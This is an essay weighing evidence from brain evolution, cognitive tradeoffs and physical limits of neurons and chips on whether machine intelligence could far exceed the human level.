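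The case that computers could far exceed human intelligence is strong on hardware but weaker on algorithms. If our ancestors would have needed more hardware to be more intelligent, the biological demands of brains are enough to explain why they didn't get it. But a much better way of thinking that ran on the same brain and used the same energy would have added no such demands, so only the limits of evolution's search could explain why we don't have it. Evolution could plausibly have missed such a method, since the human brain took its present form so recently. Its failure to find one is also some evidence that the method is hard to find, and Bostrom and colleagues caution that evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers still can't do with the best technology.

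### Selection stops before the benefits do

Selection would stop raising intelligence before more of it stopped being useful, though a sceptic could accept the argument so far and still claim otherwise. Yudkowsky reasons that, in a species near equilibrium, a little extra energy should add about the same to fitness whether it goes to the brain or to the immune system. If the brain gave a better return, selection would move energy there until the returns were equal. So when brains stopped growing, a slightly larger brain would still have added to fitness, but only about as much as the same energy would have added elsewhere in the body.

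A toy model shows why this matters. Let *n* be the size of a mind, in any units, and suppose that its benefit is *b* ln *n* and its cost is *cn*. One more unit of mind adds *b*/*n* to the benefit and *c* to the cost. Selection stops where these are equal, at

*n* = *b*/*c*

Now suppose the cost of each unit falls a thousandfold, because the mind runs on cheap electricity instead of gathered food. The best size becomes a thousand times larger, so total spending stays at *b*, while the benefit rises by *b* ln 1,000, or about 6.9*b*.

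Sceptics can point out that if the benefit of having *n* neurons is *b* ln *n*, a mind a thousand times larger than a human's is only about 27% more useful. A human brain, with 86 billion neurons, has a benefit of about 25*b*, and the larger mind has a benefit of about 32*b*.

Optimists can compare the same 6.9*b* with the gain from the earlier increase in brain size between chimpanzees and humans. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and in this model a fourfold increase is worth *b* ln 4, or about 1.4*b*. The thousandfold mind would gain five times as much. Both calculations are correct and differ only in what they use for comparison. Neither measures the full gap between humans and chimpanzees, most of which Yudkowsky attributes to better algorithms.

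In this world, minds far larger than ours are feasible, but each further gain of *b* requires a mind about 2.7 times as large, so progress stays cheap only while *c* keeps falling.

The value of *b* can change too. A hunter who can already outwit a deer gains little from outwitting it more thoroughly, but someone designing medicines faces much harder problems. If *b* is ten times higher in a modern economy, each doubling of mind size is worth ten times as much as on the savannah. The model can also include free-riding. If an individual keeps only a fifth of the benefit of its brain, selection stops enlarging the brain at *b*/(5*c*), although minds five times as large would have been best for the group.

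We can't infer from evolution that the benefit is logarithmic, so the table below compares three benefit curves. We chose each curve's constants so that selection stops at a size of 100 when a unit of mind costs 1, and then cut the cost to 0.001.

| Benefit of a mind of size *n* | Best size at cost 1 | Best size at cost 0.001 | Added benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × (1 − 1/*n*), which can never exceed 10,000 | 100 | about 3,160 | about 97 |
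| 100 × ln *n* | 100 | 100,000 | about 691 |
| 20 × √*n* | 100 | 100 million | 199,800 |

Before the cost fell, a biologist would find that the three species had brains of the same size and cost, and that one more unit would be worth the same in each. Yet cheap hardware would bring almost nothing to the first species and transform the third. Sceptics and optimists disagree about which row we are in, and knowing where selection stopped can't settle that.

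Some computer scientists also expect returns to diminish quickly for machines. In a blog post for Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, Ed Felten finds it very plausible that designing better machines is like chess, where extra computing power brings less and less improvement. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, after a time *T* it has grown roughly like *T* log *T*. Going from *T* = 100 to *T* = 1,000 multiplies it by about 15, hardly more than the tenfold increase from steady growth. Such growth would rule out an intelligence explosion but could still produce machines far above the human level. Felten also concedes that nobody knows whether machine design resembles chess.

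### Do abilities trade off against each other?

Food and childbirth don't limit computers. A sceptic can make a stronger argument from tradeoffs within thinking, where more of one ability means less of another. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig made this case in 2011 and returned to the subject in *The evolutionary limits to neuroenhancement* (2017).

Attention is their clearest example, because anyone working on a problem has to decide when to give up and try something else. In their illustration, *t* seconds of work on one thing bring a total payoff of 1 − e^(−0.6*t*), most of it early, and switching to the next thing takes 5 seconds. The average payoff per second is then

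(1 − e^(−0.6*t*)) / (*t* + 5)

The average payoff is highest when *t*, the time spent on each task, is about 3 seconds. Someone who took a drug that kept them at each task for 10 seconds would lose more than a third of their average payoff. More focus is better only up to a point, and people who already focus well may be near that point. Hills and Hertwig cite a study of student volunteers in which modafinil improved performance only in those with lower IQs. In another study, amphetamine helped the weaker performers on a word-association test and made the stronger ones worse.

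Memory may trade off against generalisation. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces, because they looked different to him with every change of expression. Hills and Hertwig suggest that a memory that can't separate important details from unimportant ones may hinder abstraction. The idea is reasonable, though this is only one man's case.

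Hills and Hertwig also have a more general argument. Suppose two abilities share a fixed budget and each one's performance is the square root of its share. With half the budget each, both score 0.71. If we move a quarter of the total budget from the second ability to the first, the first gains 0.16 and the second loses 0.21. Near the best balance, any large shift loses more performance than it gains. They think a "supermind" with better abilities across the board is extremely unlikely, though they don't claim that the human mind is perfect or can't be improved.

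People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others, but this doesn't rule out a tradeoff between mental abilities. Rich households tend to have both bigger houses and better cars, even though every household has to choose how much to spend on each. Similarly, some people may have brains that work better in general, perhaps because they carry fewer harmful mutations, while each brain still has to divide limited resources among different abilities.

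In Hills and Hertwig's argument, the losses come from dividing fixed resources, as a household divides its budget. Machines may avoid these losses because their owners can buy more computers. One copy of a program can persist with a problem while a second copy looks for alternatives. A database can keep every detail of a million faces while a separate program learns what faces have in common. People already supplement their memory in a similar way when they write things down.

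Some of the tradeoffs do reappear. A machine-learning system that fits its training examples too closely, including their accidental features, does worse on new ones. Engineers call this overfitting and can reduce it in several ways, such as training on more data, which costs money. Tradeoffs like this make intelligence more expensive, but they don't suggest a limit near the human level. The drug studies are weak evidence about such a limit, because they test the effect of changing one setting in a brain that selection has already balanced.

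### Is superintelligence a free lunch?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further and claims that superintelligence is impossible because it would be a free lunch. He draws on the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems, it loses on the others.

Hoel rests his case on a looser version of the principle, which he thinks holds throughout evolution and engineering, rather than on the theorems themselves. He asks us to imagine an organism fitter than every existing species in every environment. It would have to be hardier than a tardigrade, reproduce faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Such an organism couldn't exist, and Hoel thinks the same is true of a single mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, tells funny stories, factors enormous numbers and plans world domination.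 He and Kelly both expect specialists to outcompete a generalist at each of these tasks.

The theorems prove little here, because they give equal weight to every possible problem, including those with no pattern. Suppose you see two digits, each 0 or 1, and have to guess a third. There are eight possible strings, and any rule will be right for exactly four of them. But if 000 and 111 turn up more often than the other strings, you'll do better than chance by repeating the last digit you saw. You'll still be wrong on some strings, but those come up less often. The real world is full of regularities, and a mind that exploits them can do better on almost all the problems that actually arise.

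Hoel's looser principle must allow large differences in general ability, because people are better than lizards at an enormous variety of problems. There may well be a limit beyond which improving one ability must worsen another. But that limit could still leave room for intelligence far above the human level, just as the speed of light leaves room for aircraft to be far faster than runners. Hoel's argument requires people to be close to the limit, and he gives no good reason to think they are.

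His organism is also a misleading comparison because an animal has to carry its fur, gills and claws wherever it goes, while a program can load a chess engine when it needs one and delete it afterwards. A superintelligence only has to beat people, and it could do that at every task even if it lost to a more specialised program at each one.

When Hoel first published the argument in 2017, he cited an experiment in which no game-playing program did well across a range of fairly similar computer games. He has since acknowledged that single systems can do very well on many tasks, and he now expects AI with human-level generality within his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. The part of his argument that still holds is that, with the same resources, a specialist will often beat a generalist at the specialist's own task, so a machine that excels at everything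 will need more resources.

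## What does the growth of the human brain show about returns to scale?

Human evolution is the closest thing we have to an experiment in scaling up a brain. *Australopithecus*, an upright relative of ours that lived about three million years ago, had a brain of roughly 450 cubic centimetres, much like a modern great ape's. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 1,350 to 1,500 cubic centimetres for *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals, about three times as much. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports a fourfold increase over a longer period, from about 350 cubic centimetres in the earliest hominins (the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees), some seven million years ago, to an average of 1,499 in late Stone Age people.

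Experts disagree about how steadily the human brain grew. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, finds that it grew from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and again from 0.7 million to about 10,000 years ago, with little change between those periods or from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, fitted statistical models to 285 fossil skulls, allowing for uncertainty about their dates, body weights and family tree. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, faster in later species than in earlier ones, and fastest among Neanderthals. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* rejects the idea of gradual growth because brain size so often stayed the same for long periods.

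If the human brain grew gradually, the benefits of a slightly larger brain kept outweighing its drawbacks in ordinary populations. Long pauses would suggest that something else had to change before growth could resume. Püschel and colleagues report that growth accelerated, which is some evidence against steeply falling returns, though selection for intelligence may have become stronger.

Bigger bodies explain part of the increase in brain size. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* suggests that brains may have grown because bodies did. *Fossil skulls reveal that blood flow rate to the brain increased faster* compares 12 hominin species and finds that brain volume rises roughly as body mass to the power 0.76, so a species with twice the body mass would have about 1.7 times the brain volume. But this formula predicts only about 850 cubic centimetres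 for a hominin weighing 60 kilograms, far less than modern humans have.

Brains did not grow larger in every branch of the human family. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species that lived in Indonesia between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres.

### Why primates get neurons cheaply

Volume is a crude measure of hardware, because some brains have far more neurons than others of the same size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. Her estimate for the human brain is 86 billion. Her group reports in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* that our brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and that the cerebral cortex has a typical share of them. But the total is remarkable, and *The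 significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts it at about three times that of a gorilla or an orangutan.

Among primates, brain mass grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. In rodents, brains with more neurons also have larger neurons, and brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.6. A mouse has about 70 million neurons in a brain of 0.4 grams. To reach the human count of 86 billion, it would need about 1,200 times as many neurons, and 1,200^1.6 is about 84,000, so its brain would weigh around 35 kilograms. A primate brain with that many neurons weighs about 1.5 kilograms. (The figure of 45 kilograms sometimes quoted for the rodent brain assumes 100 billion neurons, an older round number for humans.)

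So the resources needed to scale depend on the design. Humans have 86 billion neurons, but biologists who had studied only rodents could have argued convincingly that no land animal would ever have that many, because their measurements came from only one way of building a brain.

More neurons don't guarantee more intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. The human cortex alone has about 16 billion.

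### Did cooking pay for it?

Neurons that take up little space still use energy. *Fossil skulls reveal that blood flow rate to the brain increased faster* estimates blood flow from the size of the holes in the skull that the carotid arteries pass through, and finds that it rose in proportion to brain volume to the power 1.41. When volume tripled, blood flow therefore rose about 4.7-fold (3^1.41). If blood flow tracks energy use, each cubic centimetre of the larger brain used over 50% more energy than before.

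Herculano-Houzel and Karina Fonseca-Azevedo estimated that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, or roughly 500 for a human brain. Great apes already spend much of the day feeding. A human-sized ape with a human brain would have to eat for more than nine hours a day on an ape's raw diet. The primatologist Richard Wrangham proposed that cooking removed this limit by making food softer and easier to digest. *Shrunken Social Brains?* likewise describes cooking as the fuel for brain growth in the Stone Age.

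The main difficulty with the cooking explanation is that the brain was already growing between 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago, before any clear sign of cooking. Good evidence of fire goes back about a million years, and hearths become common only from around 400,000 years ago, so cooking could have fed the later growth, which Gingerich dates to the last 700,000 years. Supporters reply that *Homo erectus* had small teeth and probably a small gut, as expected of an animal that ate soft food. But meat, or roots pounded with a stone, might have had the same effect.

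Easier access to food also explains only how our ancestors could fuel a larger brain. The same calories could have gone into bigger bodies or more babies, so the brain must have been a good use for them.

### What Yudkowsky infers from the growth

Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favor a smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for other uses. But hominin brains grew, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people who already have enough light spend less on it, but people who want more may use so much more that they spend more in total.

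He concludes that better wiring raised the **marginal fitness return** on brain size, the number of extra surviving offspring from one more unit of brain. This return depends on both how much size improves thinking and how much better thinking helps reproduction, and researchers can't separate these two effects using fossils.

Yudkowsky credits most of our lead over chimpanzees to better algorithms, so he doesn't claim that the fossils measure how much ability a larger brain adds. He argues that if size alone had been enough, brains would have quadrupled much faster. But he thinks the fossils are enough to reject the view that every modest gain in ability requires an exponential increase in hardware. If that view were right, it would be surprising that our ancestors needed only four times as much hardware, even allowing for millions of years of improvement in their algorithms.

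We can test the Jevons argument on the three benefit curves from the previous section's model, in which selection initially stops increasing brain size at 100. The table shows the size at which it stops if better algorithms let each unit of brain do the work of four, and the size at which it stops if each unit costs a quarter as much.

| Benefit of a mind of size *n* | Best size at first | Each unit does the work of four | Each unit costs a quarter as much |
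|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × (1 − 1/*n*) | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 100 × ln *n* | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| 20 × √*n* | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |

Better algorithms halve the size of the brain on the first curve, leave it unchanged on the second and quadruple it on the third. If nothing else had changed, the growth of our ancestors' brains would rule out the first two curves, which are the pessimistic ones. But the brain also grows on all three curves if food is easier to get, or if a new way of life makes intelligence more useful. On the logarithmic curve, multiplying the benefit of intelligence by four also gives a size of 400. Our ancestors' diets and ways of life both changed, so the fossils are compatible with returns that diminished all along.

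Yudkowsky's second argument uses the mathematics of selection. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, and in a population of *N* this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With an advantage of 3% and a population of half a million, the chance is 6% and spreading takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06% and spreading would take more than two million years. Evolution would have almost stopped, so he infers that the benefit of each improvement can't have fallen very far.

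This limits how far the fitness benefit could have fallen, but the gain in ability could have fallen further, because being slightly cleverer than a rival may bring a large reward in a contest for mates or status. Yudkowsky accepts that such contests would inflate the apparent return, and that a machine working on a scientific problem would get no similar reward for being slightly better. He thinks these contests leave little room for diminishing returns, but nobody has measured how much of human evolution they account for.

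### After the growth stopped

Human brains stopped growing long ago and have probably shrunk in the last 10,000 years. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the loss at about 10%, or 100 to 150 millilitres. People also became smaller, and researchers disagree about whether that explains the loss. *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that brains shrank more than the change in body size would predict, while *Body Cognition and Self-Domestication in Human Evolution* says that they grew relative to the body. The loss is about one standard deviation of brain size, and a difference that large among living people is associated with a difference of less than 4 IQ points.

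Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours but died out, which raises the same problem for anyone who equates brain size with success. Yudkowsky grants that either the fitness gains from thinking or the cognitive gains from brain size must have levelled off recently. People could still have kept getting cleverer, because better wiring could have let their brains do the same work with less tissue.

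In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They looked for genetic variants whose frequency changed more consistently than migration and chance could explain. Variants that today are associated with higher intelligence test scores became more common. A genetic score that adds them up rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. They found no such trend for variants linked to brain volume.

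A smaller analysis of 3,244 ancient people from the same region, *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, also found that a genetic score for general cognition had risen. A score for language ability based on fast-evolving stretches of DNA had stayed level.

These results fit the idea that selection kept favouring better thinking after it stopped favouring larger brains, but the change in predicted IQ is small. If the score explains 5% of the differences in IQ between people, one standard deviation of the score corresponds to √0.05, or about 0.22, standard deviations of IQ. A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score then corresponds to about 2.5 IQ points. The true genetic change could be larger, since such scores miss many variants.

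It's also unclear what selection was favouring. Intelligence test results come only from modern people, and Akbari and colleagues warn that a variant's effect in a modern industrial society may differ from its effect in the Stone Age. The variants that raise the score overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of diabetes, so selection may have been acting on metabolism. The researchers also note that in Iceland over the past century, selection has favoured variants that predict less schooling, the opposite of the long-run trend they found.

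### Brains or culture?

A rival explanation of human success is that language and accumulated knowledge made the difference, because farming, writing and science all came after brains had stopped growing. Humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but no single human brain worked out how to get there. Crediting more of that achievement to shared knowledge leaves less to credit to individual brainpower.

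A small model shows how much sharing can do. Suppose each generation invents *d* new techniques and a fraction *f* of all existing techniques is lost before the next generation learns them. The stock of knowledge *K* stops growing when losses equal inventions, which happens at

*K* = *d*/*f*

A group that loses half of its techniques each generation ends up with two generations' worth of inventions. Cutting the loss to 1% raises that to a hundred generations' worth without making anyone more inventive, whereas doubling everyone's inventiveness only doubles the number of techniques.

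Yudkowsky sets out this case against his own view at length. If learning to talk was a threshold that our ancestors could cross only once, a machine with a larger mind probably wouldn't gain as much over us as we gained over chimpanzees. He replies that we may be only slightly past the threshold. Printing seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, though it was only another way to share knowledge. Machines could go further by copying whole skills from one another. In the model, cutting losses from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the stock by ten again. But Yudkowsky concedes that perfect sharing might add much less than the first imperfect sharing did.

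He is less convinced by the suggestion that humans have crossed a threshold of generality, so that we can already understand anything any mind could. A person who can't grasp linear algebra could, with enough paper and time, work through by hand every step of a program that simulates John von Neumann and still not understand linear algebra.

Culture and brainpower also depend on each other. Yudkowsky doubts that chimpanzees would learn linear algebra in a million years even if a device could pass skills directly from one brain to another. A brain that learns well is also more useful when there is more to learn from others. Püschel and colleagues would expect the acceleration they found if larger brains and richer culture or language reinforced each other. The benefit of cleverness would then rise, so brains could grow even on the logarithmic curve. I think the cultural explanation greatly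 weakens any estimate of how much size alone contributed, but it can't reduce that contribution to nothing, because our ancestors would hardly have kept evolving larger brains, which use more energy, if those brains didn't help them learn or use what others knew.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, argues that evolution barely selected for technological ability in apes. A chimpanzee leaves more offspring by foraging, fighting and making allies, and gets almost nothing from a talent for technology. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at building a civilisation could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Once such abilities helped their owners reproduce, selection could improve them quickly. If so, the rapid rise of humans doesn't show that a small increase in brain size produces a leap in every kind of ability. AI developers try to make their systems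 useful at every stage, so they are less likely to have missed such easy improvements. This is a good reason to doubt that machines will make a similar sudden leap, but it is no reason to expect their progress to stop near the human level.

### Were we just lucky?

Inferences from human evolution are also subject to an **observation selection effect**, because we can only observe a history that produced observers. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares a universe where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one where it evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 of them. In both universes, everyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. So the fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't by itself show that it evolves easily.

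Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. This favours the universe full of intelligence so strongly that almost no biological evidence could outweigh it, which many people find suspicious. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we should reason as if we were randomly sampled from all observers. Every observer has intelligent ancestors, so we then need evidence that luck in our own lineage can't explain, such as the same ability evolving separately in other animals.

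Shulman and Bostrom take the abilities of crows, octopuses and elephants as evidence that the route from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal wasn't extraordinarily difficult. Crows' last common ancestor with us lived about 300 million years ago, yet a captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools, pass on ways of using them and hide food deceptively to protect it from thieves. Crows and parrots also pack about twice as many neurons into a given mass of brain as primates do, so they manage this with brains of around 15 grams or less. Octopuses, whose last common ancestor with us was a tiny worm-like animal at least 560 million years ago, also use tools. Elephants use tools and show some sense of number.

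None of these animals reached the human level, though. In slides on the same problem, Shulman lists the remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be very hard, or our distant common ancestor may, by luck, have had a nervous system unusually easy to extend. The absence of a second technological species is only weak evidence that the last step is hard, because the first such species tends to take over the niche and drive its nearest competitors extinct.

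The timing of evolution on Earth suggests that intelligence probably didn't need many steps that were each very unlikely in the time available. Such steps are like a series of locks that burglars have an hour to pick, when each lock would normally take far longer. A few burglars succeed by luck. Among those, a lock with an average time of ten hours takes about as long as one with an average of a million years, so a quick success doesn't show that a lock was easy. But the successes tend to be spread evenly over the hour. If intelligence needed *n* such steps, the chance that a planet where it evolved completed them within the first 4.4 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years is (4.4/5.5)^*n*. That is 21% for seven steps and about 1 in 70,000 for fifty.

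Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps in all and the last produced humans, the other six would be scattered over more than four billion years, and the chance that any of them occurred in those six million years would be under 1%. Yudkowsky thinks the period was too short for even one. That seems too confident, because clever animals had existed for a long time before the split, and a hard step could have finally occurred by luck in one of their lineages.

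A single lucky event could explain why our ancestors began to benefit from larger brains, but it doesn't explain well why their brains kept growing through many small changes. Luck in our own lineage also wouldn't explain why Neanderthal brains grew so quickly after the two lineages separated. But Neanderthals inherited the same earlier brain as we did, so we can't tell from their brain growth whether that starting point was common or extremely rare.

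## How near are brains to physical limits, and do those limits bind computers?

Physics would limit brains even if food were unlimited and birth were safe. Neurons send their signals as brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along fibres called axons. Evolution could increase a brain's computing power by shrinking its neurons, speeding up their signals or adding more neurons, but each change has drawbacks that grow the further it goes.

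### Smaller neurons, faster signals, bigger brains

A spike travels along an axon because tiny pores in the membrane, called ion channels, open and let charged atoms through. Heat jiggles the channels, so they sometimes open at random. A thick axon has enough channels for these random openings to average out, but in a very thin one a single random opening can set off a false spike.

In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin says that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). His research papers describe a more gradual decline. In simulations he and his colleagues published in 2005, false spikes began at widths of 150 to 300 nanometres, at a rate of about one every 50 seconds, according to the BioNumbers database entry *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin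 to appear*. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) reports about one false spike a second in a simulated squid axon 200 nanometres wide, and that communication broke down below 80 to 100 nanometres.

The axons that connect nearby neurons in the cortex average about 300 nanometres across, so evolution could make the typical one at most about three times thinner, and accuracy would suffer well before that. In the 200-nanometre axon, the information carried by each spike fell from 3.5 bits to 2.6 over two millimetres. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* reports a similar problem in cell bodies. Compartments less than 2 micrometres across fire by accident about 30 times a second, and probably have no room for the structures that would power those spikes.

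Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster, so speed grows roughly with the square root of width. If a brain doubles in volume, distances inside it grow by a factor of 1.26, the cube root of 2, so signals must travel 1.26 times as fast to arrive in the same time. The axons must then be 1.26², or about 1.6, times as wide. Because they are also 1.26 times as long, each one uses twice as much energy.

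A bigger brain also needs more wiring for the same amount of computing tissue. In the cortex, white matter contains the long-distance axons and grey matter contains the local circuits. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, report that across 59 species of mammal, white matter volume grows as grey matter volume to the power 1.23, close to the 4/3 that theory predicts. White matter makes up 44% of the human cortex. Doubling the grey matter would raise that share to 48–50%, and a tenfold increase would raise it to around 60%.

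Limited energy already keeps most neurons from firing often. Laughlin and Sejnowski cite an estimate that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of less than one spike per neuron per second, although the fastest neurons can fire hundreds of times a second. Energy also limits precision, because doubling a neuron's signal-to-noise ratio takes four times as many channels and four times as much energy. Brains therefore spread information across many unreliable neurons.

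Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit on what brains can do and expects diminishing returns instead. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth adds that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals use the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, which suggests that evolution has already found most of what neurons can do well. This evidence covers only neurons, so it doesn't show what other materials can do.

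### Which of these limits apply to a data centre?

Computers can use far more energy than a body can get from food. Companies are investing in data centres that draw a gigawatt, as much power as 50 to 100 million brains at 10 to 20 watts each. To get that energy, they only have to pay for the electricity and sometimes wait for a grid connection.

Size matters less too, since a data centre's owners can add another building, but its parts still have to exchange data and get rid of heat. Computers therefore share the brain's wiring problem. Heat is one reason chips are flat while brains are solid, and flat chips are harder to wire. Wires fill up to 90% of a chip's volume, compared with 40% to 60% of the brain's. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10^−15 joules) for adding two numbers on a chip and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them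 from memory, about 65,000 times as much.

Signals cross a data centre in far less time than they cross a brain, but chips also work about a million times faster than neurons, so the delay is longer relative to their speed. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, a neuron firing at its top rate of about 1,000 spikes a second fires once or twice. At half the speed of light, a signal crosses a 300-metre building in 2 microseconds, during which a chip running at a billion steps a second completes 2,000 steps. Programmers therefore have to arrange the work so that distant chips seldom wait for each other.

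Noise limits how small transistors can be, as it does for axons. When a transistor is only a few nanometres across, one stray atom can change how it behaves. But digital circuits can correct errors efficiently. If a stored bit is wrong one time in a thousand, keeping three copies and taking the majority reduces the error rate to about three in a million, so tripling the hardware makes errors about 300 times rarer. By comparison, a neuron needs four times the energy to double the clarity of its signal. Laughlin and Sejnowski suggest that noise building up from stage to stage may limit how many steps a brain can chain together, but a computer avoids this buildup by restoring every signal to a clean 0 or 1.

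Brains and computers differ most in how long they last and whether they can be copied. A surgeon takes about thirty years to raise and train, works for another thirty or so, and then dies, and most of that skill is lost. A chip wears out sooner than a person, but its owner can move the program to a new one. After a single expensive training run, a company can run as many copies of the program as it has computers for.

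Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow as computers improve. Programs can take in and produce data faster, process it faster and hold far more in memory. Engineers can move them between machines, copy them exactly with everything they have learned, and let them share experience directly. Many copies of a program each learn from different material, and the software averages the resulting adjustments so that every copy benefits from all of it. This works less well for learning to make decisions, because a record of somebody else's choices doesn't always show what caused what.

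Most of these advantages are about speed, memory and numbers. A sceptic could accept all six and still argue that a million fast copies of a mediocre physicist may never have the ideas of one great physicist. That argument concerns algorithms rather than the physical limits on neurons.

Genewein and colleagues also mention some disadvantages of digital computers. Analogue computing, in which a physical quantity such as a voltage stands directly for a number, could in principle use less energy. Digital machines also have to convert signals whenever they sense or act on the physical world. They also cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can take in whole libraries may never need to form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to give machines at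 least some of our abstractions, but they don't know whether those are enough.

### Is the brain already close to the best possible computer?

One argument for a nearby limit applies to brains and chips alike. It starts from a law that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule pays for roughly 3 × 10^20 erasures. Physicists also write the minimum as about 0.02 electronvolts (eV). Ordinary computing erases information constantly. A computer that adds two numbers and keeps only the total, for example, can no longer recover the original pair.

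Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than this limit allows. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neuroscience and graphics chips, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best a practical computer of its size could do.

Cannell's argument depends on replacing Landauer's figure of 0.02 eV with larger ones. At 0.02 eV, he says, a switch is no more reliable than a coin toss, and a dependable one needs about 1 eV. He also treats each synapse, the junction between two neurons, as a small analogue multiplier. To match the precision of an 8-bit digital number, it needs around 100,000 charged particles at roughly 0.1 eV each. At 10^14 synaptic operations a second, that comes to 0.16 watts, within his range of 0.1 to 1 watt. He adds another 0.1 to 1 watt for the wiring. On these estimates, a brain that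 runs on about 10 watts has little room to use less power.

He explains the slowness of neurons in the same way. A brain would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. To give off 10 megawatts of heat, an object that small would have to be hotter than the surface of the sun.

The brain's efficiency affects how quickly machines could pull ahead of us. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the best possible computer, engineers who had just matched it could still make their hardware a million times more efficient. Cannell thinks graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, are only one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limits. By his estimates, engineers will have made most of the possible efficiency gains by the time their chips match the brain.

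In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous blogger DaemonicSigil disputes almost every step of Cannell's argument. A reliable switch has to store more than 0.02 eV, but a well-designed machine could recover most of the extra energy when it erased the bit. Multiplication doesn't have to be analogue either. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally erases at most 16 bits, which takes 0.32 eV, compared with the roughly 6,000 eV that DaemonicSigil attributes to Cannell's analogue version. Moving information also has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

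Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy stored in each bit, and agreed that he should say so more clearly. He doubts that **reversible computers**, which would escape Landauer's limit by not erasing information, will ever be practical at room temperature. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), interview notes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Wolpert reports that most statistical physicists regard reversible computers as a non-starter. Cannell and his critic therefore disagree less about physics than about what engineers will be able to build. Landauer's law allows computers far more efficient than a brain, but nobody yet knows how to build a useful one.

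*Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements by Laughlin and colleagues in blowflies, where one bit of visual information takes about 5 × 10^−14 joules. That is about 17 million times Landauer's minimum, though the figure might be very different for other neurons and tasks. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the limit. He notes that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

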